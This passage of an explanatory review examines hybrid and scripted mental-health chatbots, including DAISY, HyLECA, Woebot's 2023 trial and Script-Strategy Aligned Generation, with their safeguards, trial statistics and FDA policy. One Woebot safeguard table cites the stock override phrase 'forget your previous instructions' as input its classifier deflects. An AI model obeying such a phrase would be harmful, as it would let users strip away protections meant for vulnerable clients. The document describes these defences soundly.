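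DAISY had learned only one type of request in each category, so its low recall on the full sets partly reflects how little its trainers taught it. They could have added lessons, but thought this might make the comparison unfair. DAISY's results also cover only the first turn of each conversation. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the table doesn't show how DAISY would compare with a current model. DAISY seems unlikely to be much more precise than a current model on questions this simple.

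Whether the trade is good depends on the conversation. A tourist who gets no answer can ask someone else, but if the clinic's program misses a patient's report of suicidal thoughts, its high precision elsewhere does not help that patient.

### What a readable trace can leave out

DAISY's own operations could only match requests in the form it had learned. For the comparison, Wahde and Virgolin added a neural network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The program compares the user's list u with the list v of each known request and picks the request with the highest cosine similarity:

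cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

One user asked for an Indian restaurant in the north of the city. DAISY's encoder matched this to a request for information about a restaurant with a given name, and matched the word "restaurant" to one called Restaurant Alimentum. DAISY replied with the price range of that restaurant, which served modern European food. Its explanation of such a reply could list every operation correctly without showing why the encoder had matched the request incorrectly.

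The five principles allow this. Wahde and Virgolin accept a neural network for reading the user's message if it maps the message to an explicit sentence stating the user's intention. They accept another for rewording the reply if the meaning stays the same. They also say that interpretability could make it possible to guarantee that a program for patients with depression never gives a harmful answer. As with stored replies, such a guarantee can cover the wording of the answers but not whether they fit the patient.

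Still, the trace shows where the error occurred. The supervisor would see that the program had looked for a restaurant by name, which the user had not asked for, and would know to check the encoder rather than the restaurant data. The encoder also chooses from a fixed list of requests, so testers can run old messages through it and count the mistakes. The clinic can log the matched request with its score, and have the program ask "Have you finished your treatment?" when the score is low. This catches doubtful matches but not wrong matches with high scores. When Wahde and Virgolin required the details in a request to match exactly, DAISY told the same user that it did not understand.

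At five operations per reply, a session of 30 replies produces a log of 150 lines, more than a busy supervisor will want to read. But DAISY needed only 15 kinds of operation for all its tasks, so a programmer can search the log for a particular kind or write a check that runs over thousands of sessions. By contrast, the traces in Du, Hoyle and colleagues' experiments often had hundreds of steps when the model reasoned at length, and searching for a phrase would not have shown which steps mattered.

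People can also misread a short trace. *The five Is* gives an example of a program meant to find the second largest city in France. The program sorts the cities by population in ascending order and takes the second, which is the second smallest. The sample explanation describes both steps correctly, but the paper was still published with the mistake.

The supervisor may also be unable to answer her original question from a list of completed steps, because she asked about a step that did not happen. From DAISY's explanation, she would learn that the program had looked up the medicine and displayed the closing message. To learn why it never asked about symptoms, she would also need the condition that made it skip the question and the condition's value at that moment. For example, the dialogue state might already have recorded "no symptoms". If a learned component had filled in that value, she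 would then have to find the message the component had processed.

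## HyLECA: retrieved and generated replies inside a scripted health conversation

A supervisor can more easily find out why a program skipped a question if written rules decide which question comes next. Researchers at Dutch and Belgian universities used such rules to order the steps of a counselling session, but let learned models write and choose most of the replies between those steps. Başar and colleagues published the design in 2022 as a proposal without results. *HyLECA* (Basar, Balaji and colleagues, 2023), by a larger group from the same project, presented open-source software with this kind of hybrid design. The name stands for Hybrid Long-term Engaging Controlled Conversational Agents, and one use of the software is to help people stop smoking.

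### One turn in a smoking conversation

Experts first divide the conversation into dialogue states, each a short exchange on one subject. Each state opens with a human-written question, such as "How many cigarettes do you usually smoke in a day?", and has its own follow-up questions and reflections. A reflection rephrases what the client has said. It is a basic tool of motivational interviewing (MI), a counselling method that draws out a client's own reasons for change.

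Suppose a client has reached the state about changes since the last session, and writes, "My big step this week was skipping lunch, because I always smoke after it." The program then works through four components:

1. The dialogue state tracker, which consists mainly of written rules, decides whether to stay in this state. It moves on when the exchange reaches a preset length or when an intent classifier detects that the client wants to continue. To pick the next state, it checks which ones the client has been through and which facts are still missing. Here it stays.
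2. The retrieval component uses BM25 to compare the conversation with the stored replies for this state only, and returns the best few. "That is a great step" does well because it shares the word "step" with the message.
3. The generative component builds a prompt from the conversation, the retrieved replies and selected facts about the client. The retrieved replies are there to pull the generated text towards the experts' style, and the facts replace a history that would be too long after several sessions. Three language models (GPT-3, BERT and DialoGPT, all now old) each write several candidates, and a classifier removes those it recognises as harmful.
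4. The selection component, a neural network built on BERT, scores all remaining candidates, whether stored or generated. The client sees the one with the highest score.

With invented scores, the last step might look like this:

| Candidate | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| That is a great step. | Stored | 0.81 |
| So you skip lunch to avoid the cigarette after it. How is that going? | Generated | 0.74 |
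| What else helped you this week? | Stored | 0.66 |
| Lunch is overrated anyway! | Generated | 0.31 |

The tracker can also turn off the generative models. At the end of each state, it prioritizes stored sentences so that the conversation moves smoothly to the next question.

A clinic that uses this design can guarantee the opening question of each state and a limit on how long the client stays there, but much less about the replies in between. Başar and colleagues hope that the generated candidates will usually fit better than the stored ones and so be selected. The client would then see little expert-written text beyond the opening questions, and nobody would have approved most of what the client reads. The clinic would also save little work, because the experts would still have to write a full stock of replies for the times when the generated ones are not selected.

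### An approved sentence in the wrong place

In the example, the program praises a client for not eating, much as Tessa's fixed messages did. An expert had approved the sentence for people who were smoking less. The harmful-content filter could not have stopped it, because the program applies that filter only to generated candidates. Even if the filter had covered stored replies, it would have let this one through because the wording is friendly and inoffensive.

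The selection network learned from expert-written conversations how to score replies. If clients in those conversations who mentioned a "step" had nearly always cut down on cigarettes, praise was nearly always the right reply. The conversations may not have included any client who skipped meals. The score measures how closely a reply resembles what usually came next in the examples, so it is a poor guide to safety in an unusual case.

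The supervisor would see the 0.81 in the log but not the reason for it, as with any neural scorer. She could still change "skipping lunch" to "skipping my morning cigarette" and score the same sentence again. If the score hardly moved, it depended little on what the client was skipping. This test is simpler than the equivalent test for a generative model, because she compares two scores for one known sentence instead of two sets of new texts.

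Başar and colleagues expect that if only the selection network worked badly, the choice between candidates would become arbitrary, but the tracker would keep the conversation on course and the chatbot would behave much like a scripted one. They regard harm as a serious risk only if the generative models fail as well. The skipped lunch is a counterexample, because the selection network can do harm there by choosing a stored sentence even though the generative models have offered something better.

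### Thresholds, fallback replies and stage filters

One remedy is a threshold, a minimum score that a reply must reach before the program displays it. A threshold of 0.85 would have blocked "That is a great step". It would also block some suitable replies, because the scores of suitable and unsuitable candidates overlap. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 top-ranked replies are unsuitable, and that the threshold blocks 30 of these along with 190 suitable ones. The program then displays 780 replies, of which 20 (2.6%) are unsuitable, compared with 5% before. However, it has no reply to display in 22% of its turns, or six to seven times in a session of 30 turns.

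It could instead require a clear gap between the scores of the top two candidates. Here the gap is only 0.07. But a small gap can also mean that both replies are suitable, so this rule tends to block replies when the program has several good options.

When the program rejects all the candidates, it needs a fallback reply, such as "I'm not sure I understood. Can you tell me more?" This works quite well for the client who skips lunch, because it invites her to explain, but by the fourth time in one session she will probably have stopped explaining. Varying the wording only delays this. A clinic might instead pass low-scoring turns to a nurse, but the nurse would then have to answer six or seven messages per session.

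HyLECA's main safeguard is the stage filter, which limits retrieval to the replies for the current state. It stops the program from using a sentence about a successful first week while it is still asking how much the client smokes. It would not have prevented the praise for skipping lunch, because "That is a great step" belongs in a state about recent changes. The filter might make that mistake more likely by excluding a suitable question about meals that the experts had filed under another state. The experts could write a rule that leads from any mention of skipped meals to a state about eating, if they anticipated the problem.

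Filtering replies by state also makes them run out sooner. If experts write 300 replies, divided evenly among 20 states, each state has 15. A client who receives five new replies from one state per session will have read all 15 after three sessions, and HyLECA is meant for longer programs.

Users in published trials have noticed these drawbacks. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with adolescents and young adults. Seven of the trials tested a retrieval-based chatbot and collected open comments from users. Going by the review's lists, four of the seven recorded complaints about repetitive or rigid conversation, four recorded complaints that the chatbot could not handle unexpected answers, and all seven recorded at least one of the two.

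### Tests of HyLECA and similar systems

The 2023 paper reports preliminary findings from a simulated conversation about stopping smoking, for which the researchers connected large language models to the framework. This is a sensible first step because it puts no smoker at risk. However, a simulation can't show whether a client would come back for a second session or smoke less, and *HyLECA* is only five pages long and mainly describes the software. The group has also used the framework in experiments with people, on smoking and on sexual health, but those chatbots relied mainly on its scripted functions, so the experiments are weak evidence about the generated replies.

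In 2022, Başar and colleagues planned to ask users about naturalness, relevance, consistency, quality and enjoyment. The reply "That is a great step" might score well on most of these, particularly if the client is proud of having skipped lunch. *Large-scale human evaluation on LLM-generated "Reflections" in motivational interviewing (MI)* (2024) comes closer to what a clinic needs, because its judges also rate whether a reflection is appropriate. The judges would still need to know the risks of the situation.

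According to Radboud University's *Responsible and Healthy Conversations with Engaging Chatbots* (2025), Başar's doctoral dissertation concludes that generative models enrich these conversations but need human oversight. That oversight brings back some of the work that Therabot's supervisors had to do. In Radboud University's *How a chatbot can give (ethical) advice on how to quit smoking*, Başar advises against using general-purpose AI to change health behaviour and recommends chatbots designed for particular topics. He sees a use for them when a client craves a cigarette at midnight and no counsellor is awake.

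Another hybrid program provides better evidence for the general idea. *Accomodating User Expressivity while Maintaining Safety for a Virtual Alcohol Misuse Counselor* (2023) describes a virtual counsellor in which rules determine the steps of the session and a learned model generates responses to what the client says. The researchers compared it with an otherwise equivalent version in which people with problematic drinking chose their answers from menus. Those who could speak freely reported greater readiness to change their drinking, and expert counsellors judged the model's outputs safe and appropriate. However, the two versions differed in what the client could say as well as in how the program replied, so the benefit may have come from speaking freely rather than from the generated replies. Greater readiness to change also does not show that participants drank less.

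Some developers think such hybrids keep too much of the script. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) argues that scripting with limited generation interrupts the natural flow of conversation and prevents full use of MI. Its chatbot, MIBot, runs on a single large prompt. HyLECA is open to this objection because its tracker ends a subject after a preset number of exchanges, even if the client has just begun to say why she wants to quit. But removing the script helps only if the model can counsel well without it. *From aligned models to trusted interfaces* (2025), a thesis on language models in health, reports that in an initial evaluation the models had difficulty writing reflections with the right emotional nuance for the context. Newer models may be better at this.

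### Retrieval-based chatbots in trials with young people

Feng and colleagues' review is the main evidence that retrieval may work better than its alternatives. Its 31 trials included 29,637 participants, mostly aged 15 to 39. The reviewers classed 18 chatbots as rule-based, ten as retrieval-based and three as generative, and could pool data from 26 trials. The table gives effects in standard deviations. Negative values mean the chatbot group had fewer symptoms than the control group.

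| Outcome | Pooled effect of all chatbots (95% interval) | Trials | Comparison of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mental distress | −0.35 (−0.46 to −0.24) | 21 | Generative largest, then retrieval-based, then rule-based |
| Depression | −0.43 (−0.62 to −0.23) | 17 | Retrieval-based strongest, rule-based smaller, generative not significant |
| Psychosomatic symptoms | −0.48 (−0.82 to −0.14) | 5 | Retrieval-based largest |

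Feng and colleagues conclude that retrieval-based chatbots had the most consistent and reliable effects, while the evidence on generative ones was inconclusive. They compared results across existing trials and excluded any whose control group used another chatbot, so no participant was randomly assigned to a retrieval-based chatbot instead of a rule-based one.

The trials also recruited different people. Only four of the 17 depression trials tested a retrieval-based chatbot, and all four recruited people who already had a health problem, while three of the 12 trials of rule-based chatbots recruited people without one. Chatbots reduced overall distress more in people with existing problems, so the retrieval-based ones could look better for that reason alone. But three of the four retrieval-based chatbots ran in messaging apps, and chatbots in messaging apps or on websites reduced overall distress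 less than standalone apps did, which could make the retrieval-based ones look worse. The data are not enough to tell which bias is larger.

Generative chatbots ranked first for overall distress based on two trials. Removing one of them, by Romanovskyi and colleagues, from a separate analysis of negative emotions reduced the measured disagreement between trials from 83% to zero. The other tested Emohaa, the Chinese program that earlier reviewers had classified in two different ways. Feng and colleagues listed it as both rule-based and generative. For psychosomatic symptoms, five trials cover three types of chatbot, so at least one type has a single trial.

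The quality of the trials is also a problem. The reviewers rated 25 of the 31 as having a high risk of bias, often because participants reported their own symptoms and knew which treatment they had received. In 17 trials, more than a fifth of the chatbot group dropped out. If people left because the replies had annoyed or hurt them, the results from those who stayed would make the chatbot look better than it was. Feng and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

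## Woebot: a trial of generated text inside a rule-based program

Feng and colleagues could only compare types of chatbot across trials that had recruited different people. In 2023 Woebot Health, a San Francisco company, ran a more direct test by randomly assigning volunteers to two versions of the same program, one with only scripted replies and one in which a large language model wrote some of the replies.

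### How the scripted program worked

Woebot started on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and offered short exercises based on CBT for problems such as low mood and anxiety. CBS News reports that, by the company's count, 1.5 million people used it. Writers trained in CBT and similar methods composed its messages with clinical experts, according to Woebot Health (2024).

Users could type freely, and learned classifiers sorted what they wrote. One classifier assigned a problem to categories such as relationships, sleep or money worries. Others identified the user's mood, what she was doing, and whether she had stopped following the prompts. Another flagged language that might signal a crisis, and Woebot then asked the user whether she wanted a list of helplines. Nobody at the company read the flagged messages as they came in.

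Woebot acted on its reading of a problem only after the user confirmed it. In the company's example, a user types "I'm worried my coworkers don't like me". The program replies that this sounds like stress or anxiety and a relationship problem, and asks, "Does that sound right?" Woebot asked every time, not only when a match had a low score, so the user could also correct wrong matches with high scores. The log then contained both the category and the user's answer.

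If the classifier's error rate is e and users correct a share d of its errors, the program acts on a wrong reading at a rate of

e × (1 − d)

If users corrected nine in ten of its errors, a classifier that errs 30% of the time would misdirect only 3% of users. Asking users to confirm the classifier's reading adds a turn for every problem, though, and a user who is tired or eager to please may say yes to a reading that is only partly right. Confirmation also doesn't test whether the reply that follows is safe. A user with an eating disorder could truthfully confirm that she wants to lose weight and then receive a reply that harms her.

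### Where the language model came in

Campellone, Flom and colleagues published the trial as *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in May 2025. Both versions had the same reduced set of features: an introduction, a conversation about the user's mood and its cause, a gratitude journal, and an exercise in which users question a negative thought and write a more balanced one. The experimental version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in all of these except the journal, which used the smaller text-curie-001. Both models are long out of date.

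The company's software stood between the user and the model in both directions.

| What the software handled | Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Classifier for intent to harm oneself or others (in both versions) | The program offers helplines and sends nothing to the language model |
| User's message | Classifier for unrelated questions, gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions" | The program leads the user back to the exercise |
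| Prompt | Rules against diagnosis, medical advice, offensive language and off-topic answers | The model usually complies |
| Prompt and reply | Microsoft's filter for hate, sexual violence and self-harm | The filter blocks the text |
| Reply | Code that looks for required formatting tags and banned words | The program withholds a reply that fails |

The software also exchanged text with the model in a fixed structure, to make the model less likely to treat a user's message as an instruction.

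Only the last check is a hard constraint throughout, and it is narrow. For the two classifiers and Microsoft's filter, code enforces the result, but a learned model determines when that happens. The bans on diagnosis and medical advice, which a clinic would probably care about most, were soft constraints in the prompt.

Before the trial, testers posed as 42 invented users, each with a short psychiatric history, a current mood and three negative thoughts. They saw no violations.

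### Results after two weeks

The company recruited 160 adults in October 2023 and assigned 81 to the generative version and 79 to the rule-based one. It excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. In this double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version.

Afterwards, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. Campellone and colleagues report no adverse events that were serious or related to the program.

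| Measure | Generative version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, on a scale from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Average bond after 3 days, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Average bond at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Readings of a problem that users called accurate | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Participants who guessed their version correctly | 66% | 34% |

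The bond scores come from a questionnaire on working alliance, the cooperative relationship between a client and a therapist. Bond and satisfaction scores were similar in both groups.

If every participant chose one of the two versions, their guesses had nothing to do with which version they were using. In the rule-based group, 34% guessed correctly, so 66% believed they had the generative version, exactly the same share as in the generative group. This is good for the trial, since expectations about AI could not favour one version. It also suggests that users can't be relied on to notice when a program starts to generate text, as Tessa did.

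The large gap in accuracy is hard to interpret because staff counted a reading as accurate if the user said it was, and the versions asked users to confirm different things. The scripted program named a category, which can be plainly wrong, whereas a language model can paraphrase the user's own words, which most people will accept. In the published example, a user wrote that the day had been stressful and, when asked about feelings, "I'm depressed." The model replied that the stress of the day seemed to have left the user feeling down, and the user answered "pretty much." The model had added a cause the user had not stated and replaced "depressed" with a milder term. A clinician might have wanted to ask how long the user had felt that way.

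Four generated replies passed the review, but the team considered them undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had typed a message in Spanish. The paper counts these as passes in its results but calls them a "guardrail break" in its limitations. The fourth told a user who had said only that they felt hungover that this could mean "having a good time and creating memories". That reply breaks none of the four rules, but it is a poor answer to someone who may have a drinking problem, and no check in the table was designed to stop it.

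### Why similar ratings do not show equal benefit or safety

The trial was too small to establish that the two versions satisfied users equally. The 95% interval for the difference in satisfaction, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2.4 points in favour of the scripted version to 1.4 points in favour of the generative one. A 2.4-point difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, which would matter to a clinic choosing between them. The company would have needed about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Campellone and colleagues say they did not plan the trial to detect differences between the groups.

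Satisfaction is also a poor measure of benefit. Linda Michaels, a psychologist quoted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health?*, called it "a fairly meaningless metric" of whether a treatment works. The company collected symptom scores, and its founder, Alison Darcy, wrote that they fell in both groups, with no difference between the groups. The JMIR paper doesn't report these scores. The trial also had no group without a program, so the fall can't be attributed to Woebot.

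Rare failures were unlikely to appear at all. If no user out of 81 suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/81, or one user in 27, by the calculation used earlier for Therabot. The number of replies is larger but not large enough. Suppose that one generated reply in 1,000 broke a rule, the same share that NEDA reported for Tessa. The chance that 2,207 replies contained no violation would be

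0.999²²⁰⁷ ≈ 11%

A perfect score is therefore compatible with a rate of one violation per 1,000 replies. Each participant received about 27 generated replies in the two weeks, so at that rate about 2.7% of users would see a violation in that time, or 2,700 out of 100,000.

The 2,207 replies came from 81 people, however, and three of the four undesirable ones came from a single session, so the replies provide less evidence than 2,207 independent tests would. The trial also did not include the people in most danger.

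The result also doesn't show which safeguard worked. The paper reports that the classifier for concerning language flagged messages from 17 participants using the generative version, and the program kept those messages from the model. It gives no count for the other checks, so the model may have produced acceptable text on a few narrow tasks without needing them. Campellone and colleagues suggest a further study that removes the safeguards one at a time.

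All 15 authors worked for Woebot Health at the time, the company paid for the trial, and the data are confidential. This matters most for the safety review, because company staff decided what counted as a pass and outsiders can't reread the replies.

### How the company explained the result

Before the paper appeared, Darcy suggested in a post for Woebot Health that the generated text may not have gone far enough to make a difference, or that people may not yet be able to tell it from scripted text. She also suggested that users of the scripted version found an imperfect conversation empathic because Woebot asked them whether it had understood. In her view, asking this shows empathy, leaves the user in charge and guards against bias.

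She may be right about the question, but the trial can't show this because both versions asked users to confirm the program's reading. Testing her idea would require a version that never asks. The paper's figures give some support to her first explanation. Participants with the generative version averaged 267 exchanges with the program and only about 27 generated replies. If most of what both groups read came from the same script, similar ratings are unsurprising.

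Darcy also argued that CBT exercises work through the user's own effort, so a cleverer program would add little to them. She expected language models to help more with engagement and with choosing the right exercise. This fits Woebot Health's earlier observation, in July 2023, that results were best when language models interpreted the user's message and people wrote the reply. Such a design would keep most of the gain in accuracy, if the gain is real, and let the clinic read every sentence in advance.

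### The closing of the app

The company retired the app on June 30, 2025, about five weeks after the trial appeared. The public version had apparently remained scripted until then. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that Darcy blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements for marketing authorisation. In 2021 the FDA had given a Woebot product for postpartum depression its Breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit a company to sell a device as a treatment.

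According to Aguilar, the cost was a problem even before the company began working on generated text. Language models added another problem because the FDA had not said how developers should test products based on them. STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) reports Darcy's view that AI was moving faster than the agency could regulate it. In *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) also cite a general preference for generative systems as a cause. Users who could talk to ChatGPT about anything may well have found Woebot's exercises limited, though this is not part of Darcy's reported account.

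### FDA policy up to 2026

In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed mental-health devices that use generative AI. It considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression, and made recommendations on evidence before approval, monitoring afterwards, labelling and the chatbot's place in clinical care (Orrick, *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression*, 2025).

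The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative medical devices of all kinds on August 18. It ranks risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The agency is considering a testing method modelled on how clinicians qualify. A developer would first benchmark the device's knowledge, communication and safety, then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*.

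The paper is not guidance and is not binding. The FDA received hundreds of comments on it, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). In September 2026, the agency's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, none of them a generative product for a mental-health condition. That count comes from *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026). Moen's company sells a wellness app, but Golden and Aboujaoude also found no authorised product.

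### Which difficulties come from variable output

Variable output makes it hard to know how much testing is enough. A reviewer can read all of Woebot's scripted messages, but Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA accepts in its paper that testing every input to a generative device is impractical, so the developer has to rely on samples. To support a claim that fewer than one reply in 10,000 breaks a rule, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 independent replies without finding a violation, almost 14 times as many replies as in the Woebot trial.

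Scripted chatbots also need clinical trials to prove that a treatment works, so the cost of proving it does not come from variable output. According to Darcy, this expense was already a problem for Woebot when people wrote every message. The question of what counts as a medical device does not come from variable output either. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, quotes a speaker's concern about products whose makers advertise one use while customers have another in mind, which can happen as easily with a scripted wellness app as with a generative one.

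Missed crises belong mostly in the same group. The FDA summary of the November meeting lists them among the hazards, along with misread symptoms and inadequate therapeutic content. Both versions of Woebot used the same classifier to decide when to offer helplines, so either could miss a crisis. In the generative version, Microsoft's filter also checked for self-harm language and might have caught some messages that the classifier missed. If both missed a message, an unsuitable reply from the model could have made the situation worse.

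Changes after approval are a separate problem. Even a frozen model gives varying answers, unlike a script, which stays the same until someone edits it. According to TechInformed, the FDA already lets manufacturers describe planned changes, and how they will test them, in their original application. This arrangement is harder to apply to generative devices because another company often supplies the model and may update it on its own schedule.

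In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin. According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. A reviewer can check that algorithm like any other dose calculator. A counselling program is harder to divide this way because the conversation is the treatment.

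## Script-Strategy Aligned Generation: expert scripts that steer a language model

Counselling has no drug dose to calculate with a fixed algorithm, but a counsellor's turns do fall into types, such as questions, reflections and advice. *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that is meant to stay close to expert text when it asks questions or gives advice, and to compose freely only when it offers reflections. Before building it, Sun and colleagues tested whether a model like GPT-4o still needs an expert script.

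### Four chatbots and one script

Fifteen research associates with degrees in psychology wrote the script to encourage people to be more physically active. It has 1,876 utterances on 26 topics, including bad weather and "should statements" (personal rules such as "I should exercise every day"). Each topic is a tree of questions, reflections and advice that draws on MI or CBT.

In Study 1, 43 adults used four chatbots in varying order during a 30-minute online session and rated each one straight afterwards.

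- The rule-based chatbot followed the tree and could display nothing else.
- The unscripted chatbot was GPT-4o with a short prompt that told it to act as a psychotherapist and defined the topic.
- The fine-tuned chatbot was GPT-4o after further training on the script. It received the same short prompt, so it could follow the script only through its parameters.
- The prompted chatbot was GPT-4o with all the dialogue flows for the topic in its prompt, and instructions to work through the tree level by level.

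The paper describes the prompted chatbot as choosing from a constrained set of valid next turns. In the published prompt, however, the constraint is a set of instructions to stay close to the tree and to "intelligently adapt" if nothing matches. The paper mentions no code that checks the reply, so the constraint is soft.

| Automatic measure | Rule-based | Unscripted | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
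| Expert questions asked | 98.81% | 12.62% | 70.24% | 96.42% |
| Topics completed | 100% | 85.71% | 71.43% | 97.62% |

Both measures favour the script by definition. The unscripted model never saw the experts' questions, so it could have asked equally good ones and still scored close to zero. A topic counts as complete when the conversation reaches a natural conclusion, and a dialogue tree has those conclusions built in. The figures are more useful for comparing the model fine-tuned on the script with the model given it in a prompt. The fine-tuned model left out about 30% of the questions, and the prompted model left out less than 4%.

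Even a 4% omission rate can matter. If a topic has ten required questions and omissions are independent, the prompted chatbot will ask all ten in 0.9642¹⁰, or about 69%, of conversations. For the fine-tuned chatbot, the figure is about 3%. The paper doesn't show which questions were missed, so a clinic couldn't tell whether they included the one about symptoms. It also doesn't show why the rule-based chatbot fell slightly short of 100%.

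### What the participants preferred

Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the rule-based chatbot.

| Rating | Rule-based | Unscripted | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | 3.66 | 3.76 | 3.60 | 3.95* |
| Dialogue relevance | 3.26 | 3.09 | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| Empathy | 2.53 | 2.99* | 2.94* | 3.07* |
| Engagement | 2.58 | 2.72 | 2.58 | 2.90* |
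| Perceived adherence to MI | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.31 | 3.74* |
| Motivation to change | 2.86 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.42* |
| Therapeutic alliance | 3.31 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.58 |
| Usability | 3.60 | 3.56 | 3.61 | 3.82 |

According to the abstract, models aligned with the script significantly outperformed the other chatbots in empathy, dialogue relevance and adherence to therapeutic principles. However, it was mainly the prompted version that outperformed the rule-based chatbot. The fine-tuned and unscripted chatbots each beat the rule-based one only in empathy, so the fine-tuned chatbot's gain can't be attributed to the script. In dialogue relevance, the prompted chatbot was significantly better than the unscripted one but not significantly better than the rule-based one (p = 0.20).

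The table contains 24 comparisons with the rule-based chatbot, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would be significant by chance. The empathy results for the unscripted and fine-tuned chatbots, both at p = 0.04, are therefore weak evidence. Chance is less likely to explain the results for the prompted chatbot, which account for five of the seven significant ones.

Sun and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning built the tree into the model and left it less able to handle questions outside the script. One participant was impressed that the prompted chatbot answered her questions and then returned to the earlier subject, which trees do badly. The small amount of training data may also have limited the fine-tuned model. Nobody tested a model that was both fine-tuned on the script and prompted with it.

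The ratings can't show whether any of the chatbots practised MI well, because no clinician rated the conversations. Participants rated "perceived adherence" themselves, judging, for example, whether the chatbot had helped them feel hopeful about changing. The researchers recruited the 43 participants through their institutions and social media, not a clinic, and 37 of them were under 35.

Sun and colleagues conclude that expert scripts remain essential. Their study supports only the weaker conclusion that a full script was better than a few sentences of instruction, at least with a GPT-4o model from August 2024. The unscripted chatbot's prompt named the method and the topic but gave no instructions on how to practise either. The developers of MIBot, by contrast, put their whole counselling method into one large prompt.

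### Choosing the move before the words

Writing 1,876 utterances and arranging them in trees takes a lot of expert time. Sun and colleagues' second design, Script-Strategy Aligned Generation (SSAG), keeps the topics, the questions and, optionally, the advice, but drops the scripted reflections and dialogue flows. Some of the same researchers had already used MI strategies to guide a model's replies in *Rethinking the alignment of psychotherapy dialogue generation with motivational interviewing strategies* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2025).

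SSAG produces each reply in two steps:

1. One model call reads the conversation and the definitions of three strategies: asking a question, reflecting and giving advice. It returns one of them or a combination.
2. A second call writes a reply that fits the strategy. For a question or advice, it retrieves the experts' text and paraphrases it. For a reflection, it writes whatever suits the conversation.

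In one of the experts' sample dialogues, a client rates her confidence that she will reach tomorrow's step goal at 7 out of 10. The chatbot asks why she didn't say 5, and she answers that she walks to school every day. In its scripted reply, the chatbot agrees that this could make her more confident and asks what would need to change for her to say 9.

With SSAG, the first call might return "reflection, question". The second might return "So the walk to school already gets you a good part of the way. What would have to change for you to say 9?" The reflection is new, and the question rewords an expert's.

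Suppose the client had answered, "Because I don't let myself eat until I've done my steps." Unless the experts had written a branch for this, the scripted reply would again agree that this could make her more confident, the same fault as Tessa's fixed praise. A generated reflection could respond to what she said about eating. It could also say, "You've found a rule that really keeps you going", which is dangerous even though it is fluent and correctly labelled as a reflection.

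Sun and colleagues let the model write reflections freely because they consider them less risky than questions and advice. That is reasonable for conversations about daily steps but doubtful for clients in distress, since the psychologists in the Brown study criticised a reflection that reinforced a client's belief that she was a burden.

Once a model rewords the expert text, its meaning is also no longer guaranteed. At the clinic, the model might change "Have you had a seizure since you stopped?" to "Any problems since you stopped?", and a client who has had a seizure but feels fine today may answer no. The published prompt for the second call has no slot for the experts' questions or advice, so it is unclear how their text reached the model.

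Without the dialogue flows, the chatbot also loses rules about order. When the client in the sample dialogue can't think of anything that would raise her score, the chatbot asks whether she would like to hear some tips and gives them only after she agrees. In SSAG, the first model call determines whether the chatbot asks permission. A programmer could restore the rule with code that removes "advice" from the options until the client has said yes, though the second call could still produce a reflection that contains advice.

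### Ten days with the partial script

Study 2 had 21 participants, and a mobile app recorded their daily steps. Everyone used the rule-based chatbot for five days. For another five days, one group used the prompted chatbot from Study 1 and the other group used SSAG. The order of the two five-day periods varied, and participants rated the chatbot after each daily conversation.

SSAG used 704 of the 1,876 utterances (37.5%), made up of 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice. Its ratings were close to those of the chatbot prompted with the full script, and none of the differences was significant. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two are comparable in therapeutic effectiveness.

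The study is too small to establish that, because only about ten people used each of the two versions. SSAG scored an estimated 0.17 points higher on empathy, with p = 0.63, which implies a standard error of about 0.35 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.9 points. The full-script version had scored 0.75 points higher on empathy than the rule-based version, so SSAG could have lost two-thirds of that advantage without the study detecting it.

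A trial meant to show that two versions are comparable first sets the largest acceptable loss. If that were 0.2 points in the empathy rating, and ratings varied as much as they did here, the researchers would have needed well over 300 people in each group.

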